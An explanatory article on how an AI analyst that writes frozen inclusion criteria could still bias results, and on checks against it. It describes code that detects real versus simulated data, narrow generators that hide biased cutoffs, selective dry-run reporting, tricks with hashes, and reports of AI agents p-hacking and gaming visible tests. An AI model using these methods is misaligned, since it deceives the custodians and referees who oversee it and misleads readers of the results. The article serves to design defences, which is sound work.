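# Loopholes that remain when an AI analyst's inclusion criteria are frozen as code

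## Frozen inclusion criteria, dry runs and the three checks

Inclusion criteria are the rules that decide which records enter an analysis. A hospital study might include adults with a confirmed diagnosis and exclude anyone whose file lacks a discharge date. Any exclusion rule can be restated as an inclusion rule, so one term can cover both. Researchers have mostly written these rules in prose, but they can also write them as a short program that takes a table of records and returns the ones to keep.

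Writing inclusion criteria as code matters more now that there are AI analysts, which are language models that write and run analyses themselves. The analyst writes the code, tries it on simulated data and freezes its exact text before anyone opens the real data. This prevents the simplest way to cheat, which is to choose the records after seeing the results. But the analyst can still write code that favors a particular answer, and it often writes the tests too.

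### How a few records can decide a result

Suppose an analyst compares the mean cost per patient of two hospital treatments, A and B, with 5,000 patients on each. The criteria exclude every record above some cost cutoff. Such a rule can be reasonable, because a $3 million bill may be a typing error and a few very long stays can distort a mean.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that 25 patients on A cost $300,000 each, the other 4,975 average $12,000, and B's patients average $12,500, with none above $200,000. With all patients included, A averages $13,440, which is $940 more than B. Excluding patients who cost more than $200,000 removes 0.25% of all records but lowers A's average to $12,000, which is $500 less than B.

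Results from real studies can be just as sensitive to a few records. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, examined how far an estimate could move if someone removed a small fraction of the sample, chosen to move it the most. Testing every subset is impractical, since there are over a billion ways to drop 4 records from 400, so they calculated each record's influence on the estimate and dropped the records with the most. Rerunning the analysis without those records gives the exact change. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, removing one observation out of 16,500 changes the sign of the estimated average effect on household profit. In the Oregon Medicaid experiment, removing less than 1% of the sample changes the sign of the estimated effect on some health outcomes.

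Other results they examined held up even when 5% or 10% of the data was removed. But a result can be fragile even if its standard errors are small, and trimming outliers doesn't necessarily fix that. Broderick and her co-authors meant their method as a check for honest researchers. A dishonest researcher with access to the data could use the same sorted list to choose which records to remove, and would then only need a plausible rule that happens to exclude them.

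This is a form of p-hacking, which means trying reasonable-looking choices until one gives a statistically significant result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) lists "which data to include" among those choices. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that an AI agent recommended removing the readings from unfavourable days in company A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users. In the simulations and applications of *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents refused to select results in one setting but p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another.

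### From a promise in prose to a program

The standard defence is preregistration, in which the researcher publishes a dated plan before seeing the data. *Preregistration and Transparency*, a chapter of Daniël Lakens's statistics textbook, quotes the psychologist Bakan already wondering in 1966 whether researchers should register their choice of test centrally, or post themselves a letter so that the postmark would prove the date.

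A dated plan constrains a researcher only if its wording is specific. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2017), in *How To Properly Preregister A Study*, give the example of a promise to exclude participants who are "distracted". A sceptical reader can't check whether the researcher kept that promise, because the researcher can decide afterwards what "distracted" means. The reader could check a promise to exclude anyone who fails at least two of three comprehension questions.

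Many real plans fall on the wrong side of that line. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, scored 106 plans on 29 freedoms a researcher might exploit. An outlier rule earned full marks only if it defined outliers objectively, specified how they would be handled, and ruled out any other treatment. Plans written on a detailed form scored better than those written on a loose one, but neither form removed all the freedom. Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Sectional Study of the Completeness of Preregistrations by Psychological Authors*, looked for six basic items, including exclusion criteria. According to Bielefeld University's summary, almost half of the 146 plans lacked at least one.

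Researchers also deviate from their written plans. Baldwin, Pingault and colleagues (2022) cite an audit of 23 preregistered articles in *Psychological Science* in their paper *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis*. All 23 articles deviated from the plan, and only one disclosed it. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* reports that exclusion criteria are among the main places where published studies differ from their plans, along with data collection and statistical models.

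Even careful prose has gaps that its writer can't see. "Drop patients who cost more than 200" and "keep patients who cost 200 or less" mean the same thing in English but not in Python. Python treats a missing cost as neither more than 200 nor 200 or less, so the first rule keeps a patient with no recorded cost and the second drops that patient. Peikert, van Lissa and Brandmaier (2021), in *Reproducible Research in R*, make the same point about the Mann–Whitney test, a common statistical test that two competent programmers can implement with different assumptions about variance. Röseler (2025), in *Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking*, goes further and argues that a written plan leaves room for p-hacking even in an analysis as simple as a correlation, unless it includes the code.

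Peikert and his co-authors call their remedy Preregistration as Code. The researcher writes one function that simulates the expected data, one that analyses data, and one that turns the output into a results section, then archives all of it with a date. When the real data arrive, they replace the simulated data. The practice was rare when they proposed it. A skim of 300 search results turned up about a dozen articles that had preregistered any script.

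Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, built a system for AI analysts of brain scans. The AI writes a machine-readable plan, the software locks it before reading any outcome, and fixed scripts do the computing. If a finding fails, the AI may propose revised analyses, but a validator screens them. In a test of whether the brain's ventricles grow with age, the validator rejected a revision that restricted the sample to a subgroup outside the permitted set.

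### The procedure, step by step

The process starts with a specification, which describes in words what the criteria are meant to do. For the hospital study, it might read, "Keep every patient on treatment A or B who has a recorded cost, and drop costs above 200." The analyst then writes code that does this.

The generator is a program that produces simulated data with the same columns as the real table. A scenario is one setting of the generator. In one scenario the two treatments might cost the same on average, in another treatment A might have more very expensive patients, and in a third 5% of costs might be missing.

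In the dry run, the code processes the simulated records before it touches a real one. This catches crashes, and it can also show whether the criteria distort the result, because whoever set up the simulation knows the true answer. If the treatments cost the same in the simulated world and the criteria produce a gap of 900 dollars, the criteria are creating the gap. The analyst can repair the code and repeat the dry run many times, as long as the final version has been through it. In the 1960s, Bakan advised students to fill in their tables with made-up data before collecting any real data. The blog post *Why I like preregistration* (2025) presents preregistration as valuable mainly because it gives researchers a reason to build a hypothetical world and try the analysis on it.

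Then the analyst freezes the code by publishing its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact text. Somebody, preferably a data custodian and not the analyst, then opens the real data, and the frozen code runs on them. It should run only once, because a second run, made after seeing the first result, would let the analyst choose again, which the freeze was meant to prevent.

A rule that the analysis runs only once has to define "once", because programs crash. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of a language model's internals, analyzed its data once, after checking that they matched the frozen file byte for byte. During the experiments for *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), one run was attempted five times. Before the fifth attempt, the experimenters wrote down that another failure would count as missing data, and that attempt failed too.

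Frozen code can also need changes once it meets the real data. Peikert's team had to alter their own demonstration after opening the data file, because it coded gender and the questionnaire items in a way they hadn't foreseen. They published the changes line by line, which is the honest way to do it, but a procedure that allows repairs after the file is opened also gives a dishonest analyst a chance to tamper with the code.

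### What a hash proves

SHA-256, the usual hash function, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody has shown a practical way to build two files with the same string. So if the analyst publishes the string on Monday, and on Friday a referee computes the same string from the code that ran, the code did not change in between.

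Showing when criteria were frozen is a separate problem from showing that they haven't changed since. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for AI coding sessions, includes hashes for its 15 preregistration documents, with a note that the hashes show the documents are intact, while the evidence that the plans preceded the data is the dates written on them. The third study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) has a freeze time exact to the second, 09:16:03 on 26 October 2026, but only in a private repository with no independent timestamp. Late registration is a real concern, since 45 of 323 clinical trials in one survey that Baldwin and colleagues cite were registered after the trial was complete.

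A hash also covers only the file it came from. If the criteria read their cutoff from a separate settings file, the cutoff can change while the code's hash stays the same. The hash also stays the same when a software package is updated, though the new version may treat missing values differently. The remedy is to hash everything the run depends on. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* a manifest lists the hash of every script, and the analysis stops if any script differs from its entry. Peikert and colleagues archive the whole software environment, including the operating system.

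An easier trick is also possible because a hash conceals the text behind it. An analyst could publish twenty hashes for twenty cutoffs and later reveal only the one that worked. Unlike a hash posted on a web page, a registry that shows every hash an analyst has lodged for a study would expose this.

Frozen criteria, dry runs and the three checks do not show whether the criteria are fair. A rule that sets different cost limits for A and B, such as "drop A's patients above 40 and B's above 400", can be hashed just as easily as "drop costs above 200", which sets the same limit for both.

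### A working system: OpenSAFELY

The nearest thing to this procedure at national scale is OpenSAFELY, a platform from the University of Oxford for research on English patients' health records. Its purpose is privacy, and nobody designed it with adversarial AI in mind, but the mechanics are close. Researchers write their code on their own computers against dummy data, which have the same structure as the real records. The platform then packages the code and runs it inside the data centre that holds the records, so the researchers see tables and graphs but never a patient's file. (Since January 2026 research access to one of the two main record systems, Optum's, has been closed while the parties settle funding.)

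Researchers select patients using ehrQL, a purpose-built query language. OpenSAFELY's *How to use dummy data in an ehrQL dataset definition* explains that the same command produces a dummy dataset on the researcher's machine and a real one inside the secure environment. Researchers can let the software generate the dummy data or supply their own.

The Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group that runs OpenSAFELY, argues that working this way discourages researchers from adjusting their methods midway. A researcher can still look at the results, change the code and submit it again, but OpenSAFELY's public site logs all activity on real patient data and links to all the analytic code ever run. Some of that code may stay private for up to 12 months after it is first run on the raw data. Before release, two trained people check whether each output could identify a patient, but not whether the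 selection of patients was fair.

OpenSAFELY's *What is dummy data?* warns that dummy data are often "cleaner" than real data, without the impossible dates and missing entries. They may also lack real patterns, such as which illnesses occur together. A dry run on dummy data shows that the code works on tidy records, but it is weak evidence that the code will work on untidy ones.

### What the analyst controls and what it knows

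When judging the procedure, it helps to assume that the analyst is adversarial, meaning that the AI system will use any freedom the rules leave to get a particular result. Not every model behaves this way.

Suppose this analyst writes the code, proposes the thresholds, builds the generator and picks the scenarios. It may also draft the specification, which other people read and approve. It can't alter the real records, the registry that holds the hash, or the machine that does the final run. It doesn't see the real records before the freeze, and it gets one run.

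An analyst that hasn't seen the records can still know something about them. A data dictionary, the document that describes each column, might show that real patient numbers have ten digits, that costs are recorded to the cent, and that 9999 stands for a missing value. An earlier paper on the same hospitals might give the average cost for each treatment and report that A's patients had more long stays in intensive care. An analyst that has read both knows what real data look like and which treatment a low cutoff would favor.

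Baldwin and colleagues have the same worry about human researchers, who can become biased just by reading past studies of a dataset. They suggest that data custodians keep an electronic log of who has accessed which variables. That would help with people, but a language model may have been trained on the earlier paper, and no custodian's log would show that.

Under this assumption, giving the analyst shuffled data makes things worse. Peikert and colleagues suggest it as help where simulating data is too hard: the analyst gets a copy of the real table with each column shuffled separately. Shuffling destroys the link between treatment and cost, which is enough for an honest researcher. But the cost column still contains every real cost, so the analyst can count exactly how many patients any cutoff would remove. That count, combined with the remark about intensive care, may be all the analyst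 needs. Withholding the cost column would prevent this, but the dry run then couldn't test a cost cutoff on realistic costs.

### Three loopholes and three checks

The analyst could write a data-detecting branch, which is code that acts differently on real and simulated input. For example, the cutoff could be 200 for simulated patients but 60 when the patient numbers have ten digits. The analyst could also propose a cutoff of 60 openly and pair it with a generator in which hardly any patients cost that much, although many of A's real patients do. Or it could build a generator that can produce expensive patients on A, then report dry runs only for scenarios in which both treatments have the same number of expensive patients.

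People who want to catch this have three main checks, which differ in what they compare.

In a review, a person or a model reads the code and compares it with the specification. For the hospital study, the reviewer judges whether the program drops costs above 200, as the specification says, and does nothing else. The check depends on the reviewer's attention and needs no data.

A diff mechanically compares two versions of the code or two sets of outputs. Comparing the frozen code with the code that ran shows every changed character, but not whether a change was innocent. The two main analysis scripts behind *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) were modified five times after the freeze, including once to fix how the script rounded small numbers when saving them. A diff would list all five edits, but someone would still have to decide whether any of them changes an estimate.

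In an independent reimplementation, a second programmer who has never seen the code writes the program again from the specification. Both programs then run on the same records, and the checker compares their outputs. In the hospital study, the checker should compare the lists of patients each program keeps as well as the mean costs, because two programs can drop different patients and still produce nearly the same mean.

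## Formal analysis: code that treats real and simulated data differently

Suppose the hospital specification requires the code to drop costs above $200,000, and the generator fills in every field, so no simulated patient lacks a discharge date. Real hospital files usually have a few missing discharge dates, because some patients are still on the ward when the hospital exports its data. An analyst could write code that uses the $200,000 cutoff when every patient in the table has a discharge date and a $60,000 cutoff when any patient lacks one. The code would then follow the specification in every dry run but violate it on any real file with a missing discharge date.

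Suppose that, in the earlier example, 100 of A's patients cost $80,000 each and none of B's cost more than $60,000. Under the specified cutoff, A averages $12,000 and B averages $12,500. The lower cutoff removes those 100 patients and brings A's average down to about $10,600. A's advantage grows from $500 to almost $1,900, yet the hash still matches because nobody changed the code.

A data-detecting branch makes code treat real and simulated data differently. It can be hidden in the handling of missing dates, because legitimate code also has to handle them and a reviewer may mistake the special case for routine cleaning. Coding agents sometimes do something similar when they write code that passes the tests they can see and fails on anything else.

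### When a program counts as clean

Computer scientists call software "doped" if it behaves well only under inspection. The best-known case is the diesel cars whose engine software cleaned the exhaust properly only during the official emissions test. Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues (2016) call this kind "doping by switching" in *Facets of Software Doping*, and also mention phones that ran faster when they detected a benchmark.

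D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017) give the formal account in *Is your software on dope?*. Their definitions leave out the maker's intentions, because intentions are hard to establish. For example, an iPhone update that disabled phones repaired by unauthorized shops looked deliberate but turned out to be a software fault. Leaving out intentions also makes sense for inclusion criteria, since a branch someone wrote by accident distorts the result as much as a deliberate one.

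Their simplest definition compares a program's behavior on a set of standard inputs. A clean printer, for example, prints the same pages from the same document with any compatible cartridge. This definition is too weak for the diesel case. If the standard inputs are the conditions of the emissions test, a cheating engine passes because the definition doesn't cover any other conditions. The hospital code also passes if the standard inputs are the simulated tables.

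So D'Argenio and his co-authors extended the requirement to inputs near the standard ones. This needs two distances, dᵢₙ between inputs and dₒᵤₜ between outputs, and two bounds, κᵢ and κₒ. For a program P that always gives the same output for the same input, the definition of "robustly clean" is:

For every standard input x and every input x′, if dᵢₙ(x, x′) ≤ κᵢ, then dₒᵤₜ(P(x), P(x′)) ≤ κₒ.

An input close to a standard input must give an output close to the standard output. A more flexible version replaces the two bounds with a function f that sets the permitted change in the output according to the change in the input. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) state it for programs of this kind as dₒᵤₜ(P(x), P(x′)) ≤ f(dᵢₙ(x, x′)), for every standard x and every x′.

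The 2017 paper uses a toy engine as an example. Its throttle runs from 0 to 2, and the official test covers settings up to 1. The honest engine's emissions are always half the throttle setting. The doped engine's emissions are the same up to 1, but above 1 they are half the square of the setting. If f allows emissions to change by at most half as much as the throttle does, moving from 1 to 1.5 may add at most 0.25. The honest engine's emissions rise by exactly that much, from 0.5 to 0.75, but the doped engine's rise from 0.5 to 1.125, which exceeds the limit.

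### The definition applied to an inclusion rule

For inclusion criteria, the input is a table and the output is the list of patients the code keeps. The standard inputs are the simulated tables from the dry run. A natural distance between two tables is the number of cells that differ, and between two lists, the number of patients who are on only one. If f(k) = k, changing k cells may add or remove at most k patients in total.

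"Drop costs above $200,000" meets this requirement because whether it drops a patient depends only on that patient's record. The code with the hidden cutoff doesn't. If 150 patients in a simulated table cost between $60,000 and $200,000, deleting one discharge date makes the code drop all 150, even though at most one of their records has changed.

Some legitimate rules would also fail. If the rule is to drop costs more than three standard deviations above the mean, a single bill mistyped as $3 billion could raise the cutoff so far that dozens of expensive patients are no longer excluded. So the distances and bounds have to suit the rule. D'Argenio and colleagues treat them as part of a contract between the software's maker and its user. For an AI analyst, a data custodian or referee should set them, since an adversarial analyst would choose bounds loose enough to hide its branch.

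The bigger problem is that the real table differs from every simulated table in almost every cell. With 10,000 patients and five columns, as many as 50,000 cells could change, in which case f permits 50,000 changed verdicts. There are only 10,000 patients, so the contract allows the code to do anything on the real data. Biewer and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty that robust cleanness does not apply to inputs outside the range it covers, and that this range is typically small.

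For example, a branch might run only when every patient number has ten digits. A simulated table with short patient numbers would need 10,000 cells changed to reach that branch, and the contract permits any output after that many changes.

A better choice of distance can close this gap. Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019, *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*) tested a real car and compared drives by speed alone, so two drives at the same speeds counted as identical whatever the outside temperature. A contract for the hospital study could ignore patient numbers in the same way, provided someone thinks to exclude them. Renumbering the patients would then count as a distance of zero, and the code would have to keep the same people.

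### How often a dry run reaches the branch

Suppose the generator does sometimes produce the trigger, so that a share q of simulated records would set off the branch. If the records are independent, the chance of missing the branch because none of n records sets it off is (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of records that trigger the branch (q) | Records in the dry run (n) | Chance that the branch never fires |
|---|---|---|
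| 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 5% |
| 0.0001 | 46,000 | 1% |
| 0 | any number | 100% |

A 95% chance of setting off the branch takes about 3/q simulated records. These are easy to generate, so a rare trigger is not much of an obstacle. The last row is the real difficulty, because an analyst that builds the generator can make sure that q is exactly zero, and then no number of simulated records will set off the branch.

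If the branch depends on a property of the whole table, such as the proportion of missing dates, n is the number of simulated tables, however many patients each contains. A hundred dry runs with 10,000 patients each give n = 100. If 1% of tables would trigger the branch, the chance of missing it in all 100 runs is again 37%.

Even if the branch fires in one dry run out of a thousand and drops a few extra patients, somebody still has to notice. A tool that records which lines of code ran can help, because a line that never ran in any dry run is worth checking. But legitimate code also has such lines, usually for handling errors, and an analyst can write the cutoff as a formula so that every line runs every time.

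### How well software can tell real tables from simulated ones

Research on detecting synthetic tables suggests that it would be hard to build the obvious remedy, a generator so realistic that no branch could separate its output from real data.

In *Synthetic Tabular Data Detection In the Wild*, Kindji, Fromont and colleagues (2025) made synthetic versions of 14 public tables with four carefully tuned generators trained on the full real tables. They then trained detectors to classify single rows as real or synthetic. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random synthetic row as more likely to be synthetic than a random real one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The best detector for each generator had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.92. With all four generators mixed, the best AUC was 0.77.

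On tables that the detectors had not seen in training, the best AUC fell to 0.60, and several detectors did no better than guessing. In a follow-up, *Robust Detection of Synthetic Tabular Data under Schema Variability* (2025), Kindji, Fromont and colleagues raised the AUC to 0.69 and classified 66% of rows correctly. Part of the improvement came from discouraging the detector from relying on features that merely identify the table. When they trained the detector on tables from one subject area, such as finance, and tested it on another, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55.

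An analyst that wrote the generator has a much easier task than the detectors that produced these weaker results. It knows which values its generator never produces. Its code can examine thousands of rows together, while both sets of detectors examined one row at a time, a limitation that Kindji and colleagues point out for data with a time order. The code also only has to recognize the analyst's own simulated tables and treat everything else as real, so it doesn't need a general idea of what real data look like.

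A branch wouldn't need a trained classifier to tell real records from simulated ones, and a classifier would look odd in a short program. Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025), in *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?*, examined what distinguishes synthetic records from real ones. In a table of adults' jobs and incomes, the real education codes were all whole numbers, but a leading generator also produced fractions. It produced too few people in some rare occupations, and it made up a 17-year-old whose schooling had ended at seventh or eighth grade, which is very unusual at that age. The researchers had also removed every row with missing values before training the generator. This is a sensible way to prepare data, but it also creates the conditions for the hospital example.

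Simulated data can also get dates wrong. *Seq2Synth* (Kwon, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested eight generators on tables that follow people, accounts or shops over time. On one set of bank records, a generator scored 0.992 out of 1 for matching the overall distributions but 0.759 for its timestamps. Some generators gave the same person or account two records at the same moment, a duplication that the real data ruled out and that one line of code can check for.

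All of those generators learned from real data. An analyst who hasn't seen the real data must specify a generator by hand, and its output tends to be less realistic. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise* (2026) attributes the poor realism of standard database benchmarks to their evenly spread values and unrelated columns.

### Why no checker works for all code

No program can read arbitrary code and reliably find a hidden branch that testing missed. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if a question about a program's behavior has the answer "yes" for some programs and "no" for others, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. Whether code ever departs from the specification is such a question.

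The hospital example shows why. For any program Q, someone could write inclusion code that runs Q for as many steps as the table has records, then uses the $60,000 cutoff if Q has finished and the $200,000 cutoff if it hasn't. This code always terminates. If Q runs forever, the code follows the specification on every table. If Q eventually finishes, the code uses the wrong cutoff on every table with at least as many records as the steps Q takes. So a checker that could always find hidden branches could also determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

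The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular ones. D'Argenio and colleagues did so for their toy engines. They took two copies of each program, gave them different inputs, and used standard rules of program logic to work out whether the outputs could ever differ by too much. The undoped engine passed, and the doped one failed at throttle settings of 1 and 1.5. A referee can also reject code that is too complicated to verify, since inclusion criteria rarely need to be complicated.

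### Restricting the language

A natural response is to make the analyst write its criteria in a small language. Suppose a rule can only read certain declared fields of one patient's record, compare them with fixed numbers, check whether they are missing, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". It can't read other patients' records, count rows, read a file name or check the date.

The branch from the start of this section is impossible in such a language, because one patient's missing discharge date can't affect the cutoff for anyone else. A record gets the same verdict in a simulated table as in a real one. Changing k cells changes at most k verdicts in any table, however far it is from the simulated ones.

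The restriction also lets a referee check how a rule treats every kind of patient. Suppose a rule reads the treatment, the cost and the discharge date, and compares the cost with $60,000 and $200,000. The cost can be missing, up to $60,000, between the two cutoffs, or above both. The date can be present or missing, and the treatment can be A or B. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of patient. A simple tool can list all 16 with their verdicts, and a referee can compare the list with the specification in a few minutes.

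A rule in this language can still depend on values that the generator never produces. For example, it could drop patients who have no discharge date and cost more than $60,000. If 40 of A's 100 patients who cost $80,000 were still on the ward, dropping them would lower A's average cost to about $11,450 and roughly double its advantage, to $1,050. The dry run would not reveal this exclusion, but the list of 16 cases would, because it covers every combination, whether or not the generator produces it.

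It's even simpler to withhold fields the rule doesn't need. The specification here mentions only treatment and cost, so the rule can run without discharge dates or patient numbers. Some specifications do need the date.

Some reasonable criteria can't be written in this language because they depend on more than one record, such as "keep each patient's first admission" or any cutoff based on the mean. A custodian could calculate such quantities separately and supply them as extra fields, but that partly reopens the loophole. If every record includes the standard deviation of all costs, a rule can behave differently when that value is larger than any in the simulated tables.

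### Testing with perturbed inputs

When the criteria do need a general-purpose language, testers can look for hidden branches by changing the simulated data and checking whether the output changes too much. Biewer and colleagues ran an equivalent test on a diesel Nissan van on a test stand. Their contract allowed speeds to differ from the official test cycle by up to 15 km/h, and emissions of nitrogen oxides to differ by up to 180 mg/km. The van emitted 180 mg/km on the official cycle. With harder acceleration in four places, it emitted 204 mg/km, which was within the limit. With a small wave added to the speed, it emitted 584 mg/km, which exceeded the limit.

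A tester who had tried only the harder acceleration would have passed the van, so the verdict depends on which perturbation the tester chooses. Biewer and colleagues later automated that choice with a search for the inputs most likely to break the contract. Since test drives are expensive, they ran the search on emissions predicted from earlier trips in two Audis. For one car, it found a drive that broke the contract, with predicted emissions of 182 mg/km against 86 on the official cycle. For the other, a hundred searches found no drive with predicted emissions above 11 mg/km, well within its limit.

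Frozen criteria are far easier to test than cars, because a program can process thousands of tables in the time one test drive takes. The data dictionary is a good source of perturbations. A tester could delete dates, lengthen patient numbers, add cents to costs and insert the code for a missing value, in various combinations.

Testing can also catch a branch that depends on a combination of changes. Suppose a tester has a list of 20 such changes and applies each one to a table with probability one half. A branch that fires only when ten particular changes are all present will fire in about 1 table in 1,024, so the chance of missing it after 10,000 tables is below 0.01%. But if any of the ten isn't on the tester's list, q is zero again.

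### Testing with shuffled real records

After the freeze, the custodian can shuffle the cost column of the real table, so that each patient gets another patient's cost, and run the frozen code on the result. The custodian doesn't have to guess what real data look like, because the shuffled table still has the missing dates and ten-digit patient numbers that could trigger a branch in the code. The analyst never sees the table or the output, so this avoids the drawback of giving the analyst shuffled data before the freeze.

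To detect the branch, though, the custodian has to check how many patients the code keeps. Shuffling spreads the expensive patients evenly between A and B, apart from chance, so a lower cutoff removes about as many from each group and creates no systematic gap in average cost. In the example, 25 patients cost more than $200,000 and another 100 cost between $60,000 and $200,000. Code that applies the $200,000 cutoff keeps 9,975 of the 10,000 patients, and code that applies the hidden $60,000 cutoff keeps 9,875.

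A more sophisticated branch could detect the shuffling itself. In real data, patients who stay longer usually cost more, and shuffling the costs destroys that link. *Measuring the Dependency Gap* (2026) compared real tables with versions in which every column was independent of the others. A common linear test did not detect the difference, but a classifier built from decision trees told them apart with scores between 0.956 and 0.995. Shuffling one column leaves more structure intact, but code with access to the whole table could still check whether cost rises with length of stay.

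Shuffling the treatment labels instead makes this harder. Every patient keeps their own cost, dates and length of stay, and only the link with treatment disappears. If one hospital mostly uses A and another mostly uses B, the custodian can shuffle labels within each hospital to preserve that pattern.

### Mixing simulated records into the real table

A custodian can also plant simulated patients among the real ones, run the frozen code once on the combined table, and check which planted patients it kept before removing them and calculating the averages. Suppose the custodian plants 50 patients who each cost $100,000, and the specification requires keeping them all. If a real patient's missing discharge date switches the cutoff to $60,000, the code drops all 50. Unlike the other tests, this one checks the same run that produces the result, so the code can't follow the specification during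 the test and depart from it in a later run.

It works less well against a branch that judges each record separately. If the rule drops expensive patients only when their own discharge date is missing, it won't drop planted patients with complete records, so some planted patients need missing dates too. The code might also try to tell planted records from real ones, as the row-by-row detectors did.

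The detectors' error rates favor the custodian. Kindji and colleagues' best detector classified 83% of rows correctly against the generator that was easiest to detect. If a branch recognized each planted record with that probability, independently of the others, it would recognize all 20 of 20 planted records only about 2% of the time. At 66%, the rate for unseen tables in the follow-up study, the chance is about 1 in 4,000. An analyst could reduce its risk of being caught by cheating only on the records that look most clearly real, but then it would affect fewer patients.

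These odds apply only if the custodian creates the planted records after the freeze, using a generator that the analyst didn't write and hasn't seen. The custodian could also copy real patients and change only their costs and patient numbers, which leaves very little for a branch to detect. A rule that removes duplicate patients might legitimately drop those copies, so the custodian would have to allow for that when checking the verdicts.

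## Calculation: thresholds that are harmless only under the generator's assumptions

A cutoff can bias a result even if the code has no hidden branch and treats real and simulated records identically, because it can remove almost nobody from the simulated table but many patients from the real one. An analyst can arrange this by using a generator whose simulated costs vary less than real costs.

### The hospital example in full

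In this version of the hospital study, each treatment has 5,000 patients, and treatment B costs more than treatment A. The analyst's goal is to make the gap look small. The specification is "drop costs above $81,300", and the code does exactly that.

The generator draws costs from log-normal distributions, a common choice for hospital bills, which have many moderate values and a long tail of high ones. The logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve, described by its mean (log-mean) and standard deviation (log-SD). In units of $10,000, A has a log-mean of 0 and B has 0.2, so the median patient costs $10,000 on A and about $12,200 on B. Both have a log-SD of 0.5.

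The cutoff c is 8.13 in these units. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, then for a group with log-mean μ and log-SD σ:

Share removed = 1 − Φ((ln c − μ)/σ)

Mean of the rest = exp(μ + σ²/2) × Φ((ln c − μ − σ²)/σ) / Φ((ln c − μ)/σ)

The logarithm of 8.13 is 2.096, which in the generator is 4.19 standard deviations above A's log-mean and 3.79 above B's. The cutoff therefore removes an average of 0.44 patients from a simulated table of 10,000, and in nearly two thirds of dry runs it removes nobody. The simulated difference in mean cost is $2,509 without the cutoff and $2,504 with it.

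If the real log-SD is 1, the same cutoff is only 2.10 standard deviations above A's log-mean and 1.90 above B's. It removes about 90 of A's patients and 145 of B's. A's mean falls from $16,487 to $14,496 and B's from $20,138 to $16,897, so the difference between them shrinks by a third, from about $3,650 to about $2,400.

| Real log-SD | Removed from A | Removed from B | Difference without cutoff | Difference with cutoff | Loss |
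|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001% | 0.008% | $2,509 | $2,504 | 0.2% |
| 0.82 | 0.5% | 1.0% | $3,099 | $2,612 | 16% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 2.9% | $3,650 | $2,401 | 34% |

The standard error does not reflect the bias. With a log-SD of 1, a typical 95% confidence interval after applying the cutoff runs from about $1,820 to $2,980, well below the true difference.

None of the three checks detects the problem, because the bias is in the specification itself and the code follows it exactly.

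Hospital costs are more spread out in some patient groups than in others, so an analyst who wanted a narrow generator, with a log-SD near 0.5, could defend it by citing a heart surgery trial. *Are lower levels of red blood cell transfusion more cost-effective* (Stokes, Wordsworth and colleagues, 2016) reports costs for the trial's 2,003 patients. If those costs were log-normal, the published means and standard errors would imply a log-SD of about 0.55. *Impact of alternative approaches to assess outlying and influential observations* (Weichle, Hynes and colleagues, 2013) covers 3,842 veterans with colon cancer, whose costs averaged $38,327 with a standard deviation of $37,388. The same calculation gives a log-SD of 0.82, the middle row of the table.

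### Tail shape

A cutoff stated in standard deviations rises when the real data are more spread out, but the share of records it removes still depends on the shape of the distribution. A rule that drops everything more than three standard deviations from the mean removes 0.27% of normally distributed data, or about 27 of every 10,000 records. The same rule removes about 1.4%, or about 138 of every 10,000, from a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also symmetric and bell-shaped but has heavier tails.

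The choice between two standard models of hospital costs can matter just as much. A gamma and a log-normal distribution can both match the mean and standard deviation of the colon cancer costs, but a cutoff of $300,000 would remove about 3 patients in 10,000 under the gamma and 17 under the log-normal. The data may not settle which to use. *Cost distribution and Monte Carlo simulation of financial risk*, a study of gallbladder surgery at one hospital, chose the gamma because it did best on one test of fit, although the log-normal was slightly ahead on another. *Improvement of the reduction in catastrophic health expenditure*, which simulated Chinese hospital bills, used the log-normal.

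A dry run can also misjudge the bias from an outlier cutoff if its simulated tables differ in size from the real one. Miller (1991), in *Reaction Time Analysis with Outlier Exclusion*, showed that cutoffs of 2 to 3 standard deviations make the mean of skewed response times too low, by an amount that varies with sample size.

### Exclusion rules and false positives

Most of the evidence on how exclusion rules affect error rates comes from psychology. In *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, André (2021) compared a single cutoff for all the data with separate cutoffs for each experimental group. Separate cutoffs shift with each group's chance fluctuations, so they can widen a difference that arose by luck. In simulated experiments and a reanalysis of existing data, they produced false positives up to 43% of the time, against a nominal rate of 5%. André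 concluded that an exclusion rule should not depend on whatever the hypothesis compares, which here is the treatment.

The $81,300 cutoff satisfies that condition because it is the same for both treatments. *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed* (Karch, 2024) showed why this isn't enough. André's simulations gave both groups identical distributions, whereas Karch gave one group four times the variance of the other, with no true difference in means. Karch ran each setting 100,000 times. With log-normal data, a sample size of 250 and a single cutoff at three standard deviations, the test found a false difference 60.69% of the time. Without exclusions, the rate stayed between 5% and 7%. The more variable group has more values above the cutoff, so excluding them lowers its mean further.

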